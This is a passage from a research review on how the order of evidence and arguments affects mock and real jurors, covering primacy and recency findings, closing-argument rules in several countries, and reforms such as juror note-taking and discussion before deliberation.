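Qiao and Lagnado infer from the story model that the order in which the two sides present their cases should have little effect on a final judgment, because a story depends on causal connections and not on when the juror learned of them. But the model doesn't strictly require this. A juror who begins a story during the prosecution's case may later fit the defence's evidence into it, which would produce primacy.

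What jurors know beforehand could affect how early they form a story. Kerstholt and Jackson studied the order of evidence and the availability of background information in *Judicial decision making* (1995), and reported both primacy and recency effects in a 1998 article on the same subject. Plausibly, background information gives people a story to start from, while people without it can only react to each item of evidence. Mackenzie (2022), who ran two experiments with fictional murder and robbery cases, noted that researchers had not yet examined the combined effects of background knowledge, order and argument strength. There is too little evidence to say when background information produces a primacy effect and when it produces a recency effect.

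### One case, two response modes

Qiao and Lagnado compared the two response modes in their experiment based on the Sally Clark case. They had 81 people judge guilt after each of the eight pieces of evidence, and another 78 judge it only after each side's set of evidence. They call the second group end-of-sequence judges, although this group also gave a judgment halfway through.

Among participants who judged step by step, the average final probability of guilt was 0.67 when the prosecution's evidence came last and 0.48 when the defence's came last. The order also changed their verdicts. Among those who judged only at the end of the sequence, order made no reliable difference to the probability of guilt or the verdicts.

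Qiao and Lagnado then tested whether judging any of the evidence piece by piece was enough to cause recency. In a second study, 93 new participants judged the first side's evidence one piece at a time and the second side's all at once. The final averages were 61% when the prosecution came last and 55% when the defence did, but the difference was not reliable. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that the recency in their first study came from processing the latest side's evidence piece by piece, not simply from hearing it last.

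Order may still have affected the other participants. In the second study, the side that came last gained 5 points, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 15. The figures for the end-of-sequence group in the first study imply a gap of similar size in the same direction.

Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts recency in complex tasks even when people judge at the end, so Qiao and Lagnado treat their result as a challenge to it. They acknowledge that their case may not have been demanding enough to make people update as they read. Costabile and Klein, and Charman and colleagues, did find recency in final judgments. Qiao and Lagnado's results are a reason to doubt that people always switch to step-by-step updating when a case is complex, but they are too imprecise to refute the prediction.

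### Were the step-by-step judges more rational?

Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty, and how likely if not. They used Bayes' rule to update each person's previous rating of guilt with these answers, then compared the result with the person's next rating.

The step-by-step judges did not differ reliably from these predictions at any stage, but the end-of-sequence group, who judged a whole side's evidence at once, did. When the defence came last, this group gave an average probability of guilt of 0.50, though their own estimates implied 0.63. In the second study the figures were 0.55 and 0.70. When the prosecution came last in that study, the group's average was too high, at 0.61 instead of 0.49. Qiao and Lagnado report this last difference as not significant, apparently because they corrected heavily for the number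 of comparisons. Without that correction, a difference this large would be judged very unlikely to arise by chance.

They suggest that estimating the likelihood of four pieces of evidence together may be too difficult. Another possibility, based on the story model, is that people forget or play down evidence that does not fit their account.

The people who came closest to Bayes' rule were also the ones most affected by order, even though the rule gives the same answer in any order. This is possible because the test relied on each person's own estimates of the evidence, which they gave after reading everything that came before. If the prosecution's case makes the defence's evidence look more striking by contrast, their estimates already include that contrast. An average of 0.67 corresponds to odds of guilt of about 2 to 1, and 0.48 to slightly less than even odds. If both groups began with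 similar beliefs and followed the rule, the same eight pieces of evidence must have counted roughly twice as heavily towards guilt when the prosecution came last.

Small errors may also have added up. The step-by-step judges' ratings differed reliably from the predictions over all the stages together, even though the difference was too small to detect at any one stage. Qiao and Lagnado point out that the questions about likelihood may also have made people reason more carefully than they otherwise would, and jurors do not have to answer such questions.

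### Asking for an opinion halfway

Wojciechowski and colleagues tested the effect of a single interim judgment, mostly on people who work with criminal cases. In Poland, 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training read summaries of six real cases. One part of each summary pointed to guilt and the other to innocence, and the order of the parts varied. Participants rated guilt at the end of every summary, and for three of the six cases they also rated it after the first part.

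The part that came last had more influence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the order of the evidence changed the final rating by 0.21 among lay people, 0.14 among judges, 0.12 among prosecutors and 0.08 among attorneys, although the differences between these groups were not reliable. The effect was larger when participants gave an interim rating after the first part. Those who rated the incriminating part before reading the exonerating part ended up more convinced of innocence than those who read both without an interim rating. When the exonerating part came first, rating it left participants more convinced of guilt. The reported test statistics imply that recency also occurred without an interim rating, but was a little under half as large.

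Wojciechowski and colleagues predicted that giving an interim rating would make people easier to sway. If stating an opinion commits people to it, the rating should have made them harder to sway. The prediction came from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum mechanics but not its physics. In the model, giving an answer changes a person's state of belief, and later evidence acts on the changed state. The belief-adjustment model can also explain the result, because an interim rating may lead people to adjust twice instead of weighing all the evidence together at the end. The experiment therefore does not favour the quantum explanation over the belief-adjustment model.

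Other evidence on interim judgments is mixed. Wojciechowski and colleagues cite an experiment in which Yearsley and Pothos (2016) found that people who judged guilt more often were less likely to move away from their initial belief. They also describe a recency effect that Bergus and colleagues found among family doctors making a diagnosis. Heard, Rakow and Foulsham (2018) did not find this effect when they repeated the task in a different format, and suggested that the earlier request for an initial judgment might be one reason.

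The Polish results also conflict with Qiao and Lagnado's. Qiao and Lagnado's end-of-sequence participants gave a judgment after each side's evidence, which is essentially the procedure that produced the larger recency effect in Poland. Wojciechowski and colleagues collected several final ratings from each of 120 people, so they could detect a smaller effect, and they used a wider range of cases. But their participants read the booklets in their own time, and nobody checked that they read the two parts in order. A follow-up with psychology students in a laboratory found the same two effects in its first session.

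Response mode, meaning whether people judge only once or also along the way, is the best supported of the factors that might explain the conflicting results on order. Pennington and Hastie, Qiao and Lagnado, and Wojciechowski and colleagues all found that people combine evidence differently when they give judgments along the way. In the two recent studies, recency was also stronger when they did so. It is still uncertain whether recency disappears when people judge only once.

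It is also uncertain which response mode better represents a real juror. The law requires only one verdict, at the end, but a juror may privately update their judgment as the evidence comes in. *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* suggests that step-by-step judgment is arguably closer to how people learn about causes in everyday life, because they have to use their beliefs while evidence is still arriving. Jurors, however, don't have to act on their beliefs until they deliberate.

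### Time between the two sides

In 1959 Norman Miller and Donald Campbell tested whether delay determines which side benefits from the order of presentation. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes how they edited the transcript of a suit for damages over a defective vaporizer, putting all the plaintiff's material in one block and all the defendant's in another. They varied whether a week passed between the two blocks and whether a week passed between the second block and people's judgments.

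| Between the two sides | Before the judgment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | No delay | No order effect |
| No delay | One week | Primacy |
| One week | No delay | Recency |
| One week | One week | No order effect |

The explanation draws on memory research. According to the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*, psychologists at Yale proposed that a message interferes with the processing of one that follows immediately, which favours the first. If a week separates the messages, people have forgotten much of the first by the time they hear the second, so the second has its greatest advantage while it is fresh. Forgetting is fastest at the beginning, so after another week people have forgotten much of the second message too, and its advantage largely disappears.

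On this account, a long trial with a quick verdict should favour the side that presents its evidence last, and a short trial followed by a long wait should favour the side that goes first. Closing arguments complicate this in real trials, because they remind jurors of both cases shortly before they decide.

Delay is a plausible factor, but the pattern in the table comes from a single experiment with trial material, and later results do not fully fit it. Miller and Campbell found no order effect when people heard both sides back to back and judged immediately, while several later experimenters found recency under much the same conditions. People have little time to forget the first side when the whole task takes a few minutes, so contrast between the items may better explain the recency. In the experiment by Ruva and colleagues on pretrial publicity, verdicts followed the earliest news stories,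 although forgetting should have weakened those most.

### People who enjoy thinking

Order may also affect different people in opposite ways. *Juror interpretations of ambiguous evidence* (Kassin, Reddy and Tulloch, 1990) found primacy among people with a high need for cognition and recency among the others. People who enjoy thinking may have used the first side's argument to interpret the video of a confession that followed, so the second argument had to overturn that interpretation. The others may not have decided what the confession meant until they heard the last argument.

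In *Need for cognition and the primacy effect* (2002), Potter looked for a related pattern outside the courtroom, but her results mostly did not support her predictions. One exploratory finding, which she calls tentative, resembled Kassin's. Among participants with no opportunity to stop and think, those with a high need for cognition were more likely to interpret ambiguous behaviour in line with the first set of information. Saad's results do not support Kassin's either, because order affected the mock jurors with a low need for cognition. Kassin's experiment is therefore the only evidence for the reversal from primacy to recency.

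## Is speaking last an advantage in court?

A closing argument contains no evidence, so experiments that vary the order of evidence don't settle whether a lawyer gains by arguing last. The last lawyer to speak may gain because the argument is fresh in jurors' minds when they start to deliberate, because the lawyer can answer everything the other side said, and because the other side can't reply.

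Mitchell's article on the prosecutor's last word, which the U.S. federal courts' Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules (2021) reprinted, has an example that involves all three. A man with a revoked driving licence is on trial for deliberately hitting a police officer. His lawyer argues that nobody would risk being beaten or shot to avoid arrest for such a minor offence, so the blow may have been an accident. The prosecutor replies that people do stupid things every day, and that the state does not have to prove a motive. The jurors retire with this reply fresh in their minds. The prosecutor could aim it at the argument the defence had actually made. The defence lawyer could point out that "people do stupid things" would excuse a gap in any prosecution case, but has no turn left to speak.

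The last speaker can gain from being fresher in jurors' memories and from making a reply that the other side can't answer, and either gain can occur without the other. A long delay before deliberation would make the last speech less fresh, but the other side still couldn't answer it. If both lawyers had to write their speeches beforehand, the second speech would be fresher but would not answer the first.

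### Who closes

Under Rule 29.1 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, the prosecution gives its closing argument first, the defence replies, and the prosecution rebuts. The committee that drafted the rule in 1974 wanted defendants to know the prosecution's arguments before deciding whether and how to reply, according to its notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Rule 29.1. Closing Argument* (2015). That is a reason for the prosecution to go first, but not for it to speak again. A committee of the House of Representatives added that a prosecutor who gives up the first argument also gives up the rebuttal. Otherwise, the prosecution could save its whole argument for the rebuttal, which the defence cannot answer.

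In state courts in Massachusetts, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, the defence closes first and the prosecutor second, according to the Boston Bar Association. The defence therefore has to answer an argument it has not yet heard, which the federal committee wanted to avoid.

Section 258 of the German code of criminal procedure gives the defendant the last word. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) explains that German courts have extended this right to defence lawyers. If the prosecution responds to the defence's closing argument, the defence may speak again, and the prosecution may not reply. Germany's highest criminal court, the BGH (2009), says the purpose is to let defendants present their view immediately before the court deliberates. Switzerland also gives the accused the last word (Stoll, 2018).

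In England, the defence gives its closing speech after the prosecution. Under *The Criminal Procedure Rules 2020* (2020), as they stood in October 2022, the prosecutor could make a closing speech only if the defendant had a lawyer or had called another witness to the facts, or if the court allowed it. The defendant could then speak. The defence therefore makes the last argument, but the judge sums up the evidence for the jury afterwards.

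### The burden of proof

The usual justification for letting the prosecution speak last is that it has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the defence only has to leave a reasonable doubt. An editorial in the Minnesota Daily, a student newspaper, argued that the presumption of innocence already gives defendants the benefit of the doubt, so prosecutors should be able to answer the defence at the end, as long as they introduce no new facts or arguments. A Tennessee court rule gives the state the right to open and close because it has the burden of proof, but forbids it to use this right to stop the defendant from fully answering its arguments. The state can't follow this rule literally, because its rebuttal is itself an argument that the defendant has not answered.

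One objection to giving the prosecution an extra turn is that it makes conviction easier, when the burden of proof exists to make conviction difficult. German law also presumes innocence but gives the defendant the last word.

The burden of proof may justify giving the prosecution a reply, but it does not obviously justify denying the defence a chance to answer that reply. A court could let the defence respond once more. According to a trial manual hosted by NYU Law, some judges do so when a prosecutor has obviously saved most of the argument for rebuttal, a tactic lawyers call sandbagging. In a federal case published by FindLaw, the trial judge ordered a new trial because the government had raised an argument in rebuttal that it had not mentioned in its first closing. But one side has to speak last, so each additional turn gives the other side the same complaint.

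Mitchell acknowledges that the defence has some advantages too. Its closing argument can be as long as the prosecution's first one or longer, while the rebuttal often lasts only five to seven minutes. A prosecutor who saves arguments for the rebuttal also lets the defence set the agenda, and jurors may find the tactic unfair. Defence lawyers try to predict the rebuttal and answer it beforehand, or they ask the jurors to answer it for them. Mitchell doubts that asking jurors does much except make the lawyer feel better.

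Mitchell worries most about misleading arguments that he could easily refute if he had another turn. He can't predict them, and jurors may lack the experience to see through them. If he is right, a turn the other side can't answer helps bad arguments more than good ones, because a good argument would survive a reply. A member of the public sent Mitchell's article to the federal rules committee and asked it to abolish the government's rebuttal (Kerzetski, 2020, *Suggest Change to Fed. R. Civ. P. 29.1*). The committee put the suggestion on its agenda for May 2021.

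### One theft case in three orders

Engel and colleagues tested whether the difference between the American and German rules could affect verdicts. They asked people to judge Hans H., whose employer accused him of stealing €5,200 from the company safe. Only eight people had access to the safe. Someone last opened it at 7:14 p.m., and a technician was "at least 99%" certain that he had seen Hans hurry out of the accounts office about a minute later. But a manager saw Hans at 8 p.m., in different clothes, at a school that she said was 45 to 50 minutes away. Each piece of evidence came with a brief argument from the prosecution or the defence. Participants did the study online and could not reread anything.

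In the first study, 221 people saw either the incriminating evidence first or a mixture of both sides' evidence. Temple Law reports that 32% convicted when the incriminating evidence came first and 40% when the evidence was mixed, a difference that chance could easily explain. The order had a more reliable effect on estimates of the probability of guilt. Among people who gave no interim opinion, these estimates averaged 52% when the incriminating evidence came first and 64% when the evidence was mixed.

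The second study had 332 participants and added a third order, with the exonerating evidence first. Some participants also had to say, halfway through, which verdict they were leaning towards. The published results imply these figures:

| Evidence seen first | Leaned towards guilty halfway | Convicted, after stating a leaning | Convicted, without stating a leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 61% | 33% | 28% |
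| Mixed | 27% | 45% | 41% |
| Exonerating | 12% | 58% | 55% |

The side whose evidence came last had the advantage. The gap of about 25 points between the top and bottom rows is much too large to be due to chance. The comparisons with the mixed order are less certain, and the one between the first two rows narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Estimates of the probability of guilt showed the same pattern but differed by less, from 53% in the top row to 64% in the bottom row among those who stated a leaning.

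Engel and colleagues expected that stating a leaning might strengthen the influence of the early evidence, but it didn't noticeably do so. Most people who saw only incriminating evidence at first leaned towards guilty, yet that group convicted least often in the end. The researchers say participants corrected for the bias in what they had seen first. "Overcorrected" would be more accurate, since a successful correction would have made the final verdicts the same regardless of the order of the evidence.

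This result differs from that of Wojciechowski and colleagues, who found that an interim judgment made recency stronger. The two results may be compatible, because Engel and colleagues' estimate of the effect of stating a leaning is imprecise. Their data are consistent with anything from an 18-point reduction in the order effect on estimated guilt to a 10-point increase. That range is too wide to support their conclusion that courts need not worry about judges or jurors forming provisional opinions.

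Engel and colleagues recommend in their title that the defendant should have the last word. That recommendation also depends on their judgment that false convictions are much worse than false acquittals. By their own calculation, the evidence in this case made Hans's guilt more than 99.9% probable, so putting the defence's evidence last led more people to acquit someone who was almost certainly guilty.

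Engel and colleagues reordered evidence, not closing speeches, so neither side could listen to the other and respond. In the first study, a detective testified that Hans had repaid a loan, and Hans then explained where he had got the money. The researchers rewrote his explanation for the second study so that it would make sense before the detective's testimony. This made the three orders comparable, but it also removed part of what a real defendant gains by speaking later. The experiment tests whether being heard most recently helps a side, but not whether a side gains by answering its opponent or by speaking when its opponent can no longer reply. Engel and colleagues caution that a long trial might neutralize order effects in closing arguments. The research later appeared in a journal as Engel, Timme and Glöckner (2020), *Coherence-based reasoning and order effects in legal judgments*, the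 article that Temple Law describes.

### Opening statements favour speaking early

Experiments on opening statements, however, suggest that speaking early helps the defence. Engel and colleagues describe one by Wells, Wrightsman and Miene (1985), in which the defence was more likely to win an acquittal if it made its opening statement early, ideally before the prosecution's. Defence lawyers may therefore be at a disadvantage if they wait to make theirs until the prosecution has presented its evidence.

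Pyszczynski and Wrightsman (1981) varied whether each side's opening statement was brief or gave a full preview of its evidence. Convictions were less common when only the defence gave a full preview than when both sides or neither did. When the prosecution gave a full preview, a full preview by the defence did not reduce convictions. This fits the story model, since the first complete account could help jurors interpret the testimony that follows.

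Speaking early can influence how jurors first hear the witnesses only if the evidence is still to come. It could therefore help in opening statements, even if speaking late helps in closing arguments.

An experiment by Insko (1962), also described by Engel and colleagues, suggests that answering the other side may matter more than speaking first or last. Mock jurors read a statement from each side in a criminal case. Some statements presented only their own side's points, while others also discussed and dismissed the opposing evidence. The second statement had more influence when it dealt with the opposing evidence and the first did not. When jurors knew from the start that the facts were in dispute, the first statement had more influence if only it dealt with the opposing evidence. A lawyer who speaks first can therefore gain by answering the other side in advance, although only the second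 speaker can be sure what the other side will argue.

### When the reply follows the first speech too closely

Hearing the other side first can also be a disadvantage. In *The Last Word in Court* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2005), German defence lawyers read the file of a rape case, saw a prosecutor's demand for either 12 or 34 months in prison, and then recommended a sentence. Those who saw the higher demand recommended longer sentences for their own client. This is an example of anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just considered.

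None of the lawyers reported trying to accommodate the prosecutor. They described strategies such as asking for the lowest possible sentence or demanding an acquittal. The researchers then gave each prosecution demand, together with a recommendation from a defence lawyer who had seen it, to a group of judges and prosecutors acting as trial judges. This group also imposed longer sentences after the higher demand, partly because the defence's recommendation, which should have offset the demand, was higher too.

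This experiment always put the prosecution first, so it can't show whether the defence would do better by going first. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reports further experiments with Viola Rost that reversed the order while keeping both demands the same. Judges gave lower sentences when the defence's demand came first. In a shoplifting case, raising the prosecutor's demand from three months to nine increased sentences only if the prosecutor spoke first.

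A larger experiment did not find this advantage for the first speaker. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, gave 475 German law students a manslaughter file and the two closing arguments, in either order. All parties agreed that the defendant was guilty, and the students only had to choose the length of the prison sentence. The average sentences, in months, were:

| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Prosecution spoke first | Defence spoke first |
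|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Both demands influenced the sentence, but their order made almost no difference. The data are consistent with an average gap of up to about five months in either direction, which is small compared with sentences of over seven years. The students could turn back and reread the first speech, which may have weakened any order effect. Imhoff and Nickolaus consider this setup realistic because German judges take notes and have both demands in front of them when they decide.

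They conclude that the usual order does not put the defence at an unfair disadvantage, and they doubt that experienced lawyers would easily let a prosecutor's demand influence their own. Their experiment did not test this, because they fixed the defence's demand in advance. The lawyers studied by Englich and colleagues did change their recommendations. A defence lawyer who speaks second may therefore still ask for too long a sentence, even if the order of two fixed speeches has no effect on a judge.

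### What is known about the last argument

Imhoff and Nickolaus came closest to testing the order of closing speeches, and they found no advantage in speaking last. But a judge choosing a sentence between two numbers has a different task from a juror deciding whether someone is guilty. Kassin and colleagues varied the order of arguments in a case about guilt, and found that some jurors gave more weight to the first argument and others to the last. The evidence that lawyers gain simply from arguing last is therefore much weaker than the evidence that strong testimony has more influence at the end of a short case.

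None of these experiments tests Mitchell's complaint that the defence has no chance to answer the rebuttal. Experimenters could test it by showing every mock jury the same three closing speeches and letting half of the juries also hear a defence reply to the last one. The defence lawyer would have to write the reply after hearing the rebuttal. If the reply lowered convictions, experimenters would need a third condition, in which the defence spoke again but only repeated its earlier points, to tell whether the defence had gained from answering the prosecutor or merely from speaking last.

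## Which trial procedures keep jurors from settling on a story too early?

Courts can change what jurors know and what they may do while the evidence is being presented, though they seldom change which side speaks first or last. Most such reforms aim to help jurors remember and understand a case, which does not necessarily keep them from deciding early. A juror may understand all of the prosecution's evidence and still adopt its story before the defence has called a witness.

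Early commitment is also harder to measure than understanding. Asking jurors for an opinion during the trial may change how they reason, and asking them after the verdict relies on their memory of when they began to favor one side.

### Warnings to keep an open mind

A warning to postpone judgment doesn't give jurors another way to make sense of the testimony. Carlson and Russo's participants still distorted evidence after watching a court's warning video. Everyone in those experiments saw the video, so the results don't rule out that it reduced the distortion.

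Jurors in real trials also start leaning towards one side before they have heard both. In *Speaking rights*, Hannaford-Agor, Hans and Munsterman (2002) surveyed jurors after civil trials in Arizona. Of 613 who had served under the traditional rules, a third said they had begun to lean before the defendant presented any evidence, and just over half before the closing arguments. These jurors could still change sides, but they heard much of the trial while favouring one.

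### The law before the evidence

If the judge explains the law at the start of the trial as well as at the end, jurors hear in advance what the evidence has to establish and can notice, for example, that nobody has yet testified about intent. Critics fear that early instruction will instead suggest a verdict to jurors, who will then interpret the evidence to fit it.

The Scottish Government's *Methods of conveying information to jurors* (2018), a review of research on jury reforms, describes two experiments that tested this. Vicki Smith (1991) showed 125 people a two-and-a-half-hour video of a homicide trial. They heard the judge's instructions before the evidence, after it, at both points or not at all. Midway through, Smith asked whether they had formed a view about the verdict. Those who had already heard the law were more likely to be putting off the decision. Bourgeois and colleagues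 (1995) asked a similar question halfway through an audiotaped civil trial and found that early instruction made no difference. Neither result supports the critics, but only Smith's is evidence that early instruction delays jurors' decisions.

Smith also relied on self-reports. A juror who has just heard the definitions of murder and manslaughter may hesitate to choose between them but still lean strongly towards conviction.

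The evidence that early instruction improves understanding is stronger. Smith's participants had trouble applying the law to new cases, but those who heard it both before and after the evidence did better than those who heard it only afterwards. Hearing it only beforehand did not help. In an experiment by ForsterLee and Horowitz (1997), 120 people watched a civil trial in which some plaintiffs had better claims than others. Those who heard the law before the evidence distinguished the claims better and remembered more of the evidence. They may have remembered more partly because of the timing of the test, since the other group heard the instructions between the evidence and the questions.

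Early instruction can fail if the judge doesn't foresee an issue that comes up later, or if jurors don't understand the law either time they hear it. More explanation may help them understand. *Evaluating witness testimony* (Helm, 2021) tested a direction that explained to mock jurors how false memories arise. The direction changed what they knew about memory, and how well they applied that knowledge to the case, more than a basic warning did. English judges usually give directions on eyewitness identification after the witness has testified, but they may also give one at the outset.

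### Notes and questions

A juror who wrote down the details of an alibi in the first week can compare them with what another witness says in the third week. In one of the largest experiments in the Scottish review, Horowitz and Bordens (2002) had 576 people watch a civil trial and deliberate. They let half the juries take notes, then collected the notes and asked everyone what they remembered. The note-takers recalled more of the relevant facts.

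How jurors take notes also affects how much they remember. Hope and colleagues (2014) gave some mock jurors a notebook with a section for each witness and each stage of the trial. These jurors remembered more than those who wrote on blank paper. The blank-paper group did only slightly better than people without notes. Practice alone seems to help less. Lorek, Centifanti and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Prior Trial Experience on Mock Jurors’ Note Taking*, showed 60 students two trials a week apart. The students wrote down an average of 48 correct details in the second trial, compared with 41 in the first, but did not reliably recall more.

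Heuer and Penrod found no benefit to memory from note-taking in 67 real trials in Wisconsin. However, the jurors could take the memory questionnaire home. They returned it about two days later on average and did not have their notes to consult.

These experiments measured memory, not when jurors made up their minds. Notes could help jurors remember early evidence, which should reduce recency effects, but a juror who already favours one side may write down mostly what supports it. In a second field experiment, Heuer and Penrod found that jurors took proportionally more notes on the defence's case than on the prosecution's, so at least these jurors had not stopped paying attention after hearing the first side.

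Jurors who can submit questions for witnesses can ask for a missing part of the story instead of inventing it. In Arizona, jurors write their questions down and the judge decides whether to put them to the witness. *Juror Discussions During Civil Trials* (Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues, 2003) describes a juror who wanted to know whether the other passenger in a car would not also have been hurt. The question was a good test of the plaintiff's story, but the judge did not let the witness answer it. Judges often refuse a question because the witness has no first-hand knowledge of the answer, and the witness who does may already have left.

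Dann, Hans and Kaye (2004) let some mock juries both ask questions and take notes in a trial that turned on disputed DNA evidence. These juries understood the evidence no better than juries allowed to do neither. Jurors may also be too intimidated to ask questions. In a survey of 361 jurors in six English courts, two-thirds had wanted to ask something during the trial, but only half of those felt they could.

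### Discussing the evidence during the trial

Most American courts forbid jurors to discuss a case, even with one another, until they begin deliberating. In 1995 the Arizona Supreme Court relaxed this rule as part of a broad reform of jury trials. A committee had recommended the change for both civil and criminal cases, but the court adopted it only for civil ones. Jurors may discuss the evidence during breaks if they are in the jury room, all of them are present, and they reserve judgment about the outcome.

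Supporters of letting jurors discuss evidence during the trial argued that jurors interpret testimony as they hear it, even when they aren't allowed to talk about it. If one juror misunderstands a witness in the first week, the mistake can affect how that juror hears later witnesses. By deliberation, the others may not remember the testimony well enough to correct the mistake. Discussion could also make jurors more cautious, because they would discover that others saw the same witness differently.

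Opponents predicted that jurors would commit themselves sooner. People who have stated an opinion in front of others may feel obliged to defend it, which would benefit the plaintiff, who presents evidence first. The psychologist Robert MacCoun warned that jurors might come to share biases before they had heard everything. Their final deliberation would then be less likely to correct those biases, because nobody would bring a fresh view.

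#### The randomized field study

In 1997 and 1998, Arizona courts tested the reform in real trials by randomly assigning civil cases in four counties to juries that could or could not discuss the evidence. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues collected questionnaires from 161 trials, 85 with discussion and 76 without.

Jurors who could discuss the evidence showed no sign of committing earlier. Among them, 32.5% said they had begun to lean toward one side before the defendant's evidence, compared with 33.5% of jurors who could not discuss it. The two groups also reported changing their minds about equally often. Verdicts agreed with the judge's view of the evidence in 82% of trials with discussion and 86% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

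About four in five jurors who held discussions said that talking had helped them understand the evidence, but the researchers did not test their understanding.

The two groups differed less in their behavior than in the rules they were given. Of the juries allowed to discuss the evidence, 31% never did, often because the trial was short or someone was out of the room. Of the jurors forbidden to discuss it, 14% admitted talking to other jurors anyway. If discussion leads jurors to commit early, this overlap would make the effect harder to detect. The jurors also had to recall, after agreeing on a verdict, when they had first begun to lean toward one side.

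#### What jurors said in the jury room

Diamond and colleagues did not have to rely on jurors' memories, because the Arizona Supreme Court let them film 50 civil trials in Tucson, along with the jurors' conversations during breaks and their deliberations. More than 95% of jurors agreed to take part, but the lawyers and parties agreed in only 22% of eligible trials, so the cases may not be typical. Thirty-seven of the juries could discuss the evidence before deliberations began, and the other 13 had to wait.

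The recordings support the prediction about understanding. In five long trials, the researchers checked 244 exchanges in which jurors asked or disagreed about facts in the testimony. The jurors reached a correct account in 216 of them and were clearly wrong in just one. Most of the rest went unanswered or could not be checked. These jurors might have corrected the same mistakes later, during deliberation, so the figures do not show how much they gained by talking early. But in the randomly assigned cases, jurors who could discuss the evidence rated expert testimony easier to follow, at 5.35 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.65 for the others.

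Jurors did not always reserve judgment. In 22 (63%) of the 35 juries that were allowed to discuss the case and had a break in which to do so, at least one juror said what the verdict or damages should be, or invited others to. The researchers counted 201 such statements. Among the juries that were not allowed to discuss the case, they found such statements in only one, which a bailiff had mistakenly told to begin deliberating.

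These remarks occurred in only 11% of the ten-minute periods available for discussion, and 79% of the remarks came after a defence witness had testified. Of the statements about who was liable, 89 favoured the defendant and 34 favoured the plaintiff, whose side was heard first. In one car-accident case, a juror asked "Can we reach a verdict now?" while the plaintiff was still presenting evidence, because the jurors had begun to think the lawsuit was a waste of time. Other jurors sometimes objected to premature opinions, but in 10 of the 22 juries nobody did so explicitly.

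Jurors did not always vote in line with their early statements. In 11 of the 20 cases that the researchers could trace to the final vote, at least one juror had abandoned an earlier position on liability. This is weaker evidence of open minds than it seems, because about four jurors per case had made early statements and a case counted as changed even if only one of them switched.

Diamond and colleagues also compared the juries' decisions on liability with what the judge would have decided:

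| Early verdict statements | Jury agreed with the judge | Jury disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0 |
| 1 to 6 | 10 | 1 |
| 9 or more | 6 | 4 |

If early statements were unrelated to disagreement, chance would produce a difference this large between the bottom row and the other two about once in 40 times. Even so, the statements may not have caused the disagreements. In two of the four cases in the bottom row, the judge thought the evidence was evenly balanced, so a jury could reasonably have gone either way.

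The other two cases suggest a different problem. Both involved car accidents in which the driver and the injured person might share the blame. During the trial, the jurors assumed that a plaintiff partly at fault could recover nothing, and they learned only at the end that they could divide responsibility. Both juries found for the defendant, though the judge would have awarded some damages. In two similar cases, the lawyers had mentioned shared fault in their opening statements, and the jurors understood the issue and divided the blame. Early discussion may therefore be riskier when jurors don't yet know which verdicts are possible.

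#### An experiment that found bias

Norbert Kerr and Jiin Jung (2018) let some mock juries discuss a civil case once, between the plaintiff's evidence and the defendant's. According to Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation*, the share of verdicts for the plaintiff differed by 26.5 percentage points between juries that could and could not hold this discussion. Kerr and Jung also varied whether the strong evidence came early or late and which side it favoured, to separate the effect of timing from the effect of hearing a particular side.

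Evidence that came after the discussion had more influence on the verdict, although opponents of Arizona's reform had expected early evidence to gain influence. Kerr and Jung think jurors treated the earlier evidence as "already covered" and concentrated on the rest when they deliberated. If they are right, jurors stop thinking about the first half of the evidence too early, rather than settling on a verdict too early.

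The field studies could have missed such a bias because it does not consistently help one side. If the strongest late evidence favours the plaintiff in some trials and the defendant in others, discussion could change many verdicts without changing the share of trials that plaintiffs win. Kerr and Jung could detect the bias because they controlled when the strong evidence came.

Diamond and colleagues found that plaintiffs won 64% of 28 cases with discussion and 67% of 12 without. With so few cases, the data are compatible with a true difference of about 30 points in either direction, so even an effect as large as Kerr and Jung's could have gone unnoticed.

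Kerr and Jung's juries also talked just once, halfway through the evidence, whereas Arizona jurors could talk at every suitable break and tended to discuss whatever they had just heard. By the end of a long trial, the Arizona jurors might have discussed nearly all the evidence, leaving little that seemed new. Kerr and Jung expect less bias if the last discussion comes close to the end. They suggest that regular discussions might help but have not tested this.

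Kerr and Jung's experiment is better evidence than the Arizona recordings that discussion can change a verdict, because its juries judged the same evidence with and without discussion. The recordings are more useful for seeing what jurors do when they are free to talk. Neither shows whether frequent discussion over several days biases verdicts. To find out, researchers would have to show many juries the same long trial and vary only the times at which jurors could discuss it.

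By 2018, Colorado, Indiana, Maryland, Michigan and the District of Columbia had also allowed some discussion before deliberation. Kerr and Jung recommend keeping the traditional ban until there is more research. Diamond and colleagues think either policy is defensible and suggest that judges might permit discussion only in long trials. They also propose posting the rules in the jury room and choosing a temporary discussion leader, because the jurors often talked while some of them were absent and judges rarely repeated the instructions.

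### Making jurors consider the other side

Making jurors argue against a growing preference may not stop them from interpreting evidence to fit it. Carbone asked some of his mock jurors to justify their decisions and others to play devil's advocate as they considered each piece of evidence. Neither request reduced coherence shifts. Perhaps people can produce an objection when asked and still not find it convincing.

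Carbone also tested whether jurors would keep a more open mind if they heard the defence sooner. Some read the defence's case immediately after the prosecution's, and others read it after a delay. Coherence shifts were slightly smaller without the delay, but only among jurors who acquitted, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = .09). Because Carbone randomly assigned only the timing, jurors who acquitted in the two groups may also have differed in other ways, so the result is at most a reason to run a larger experiment.

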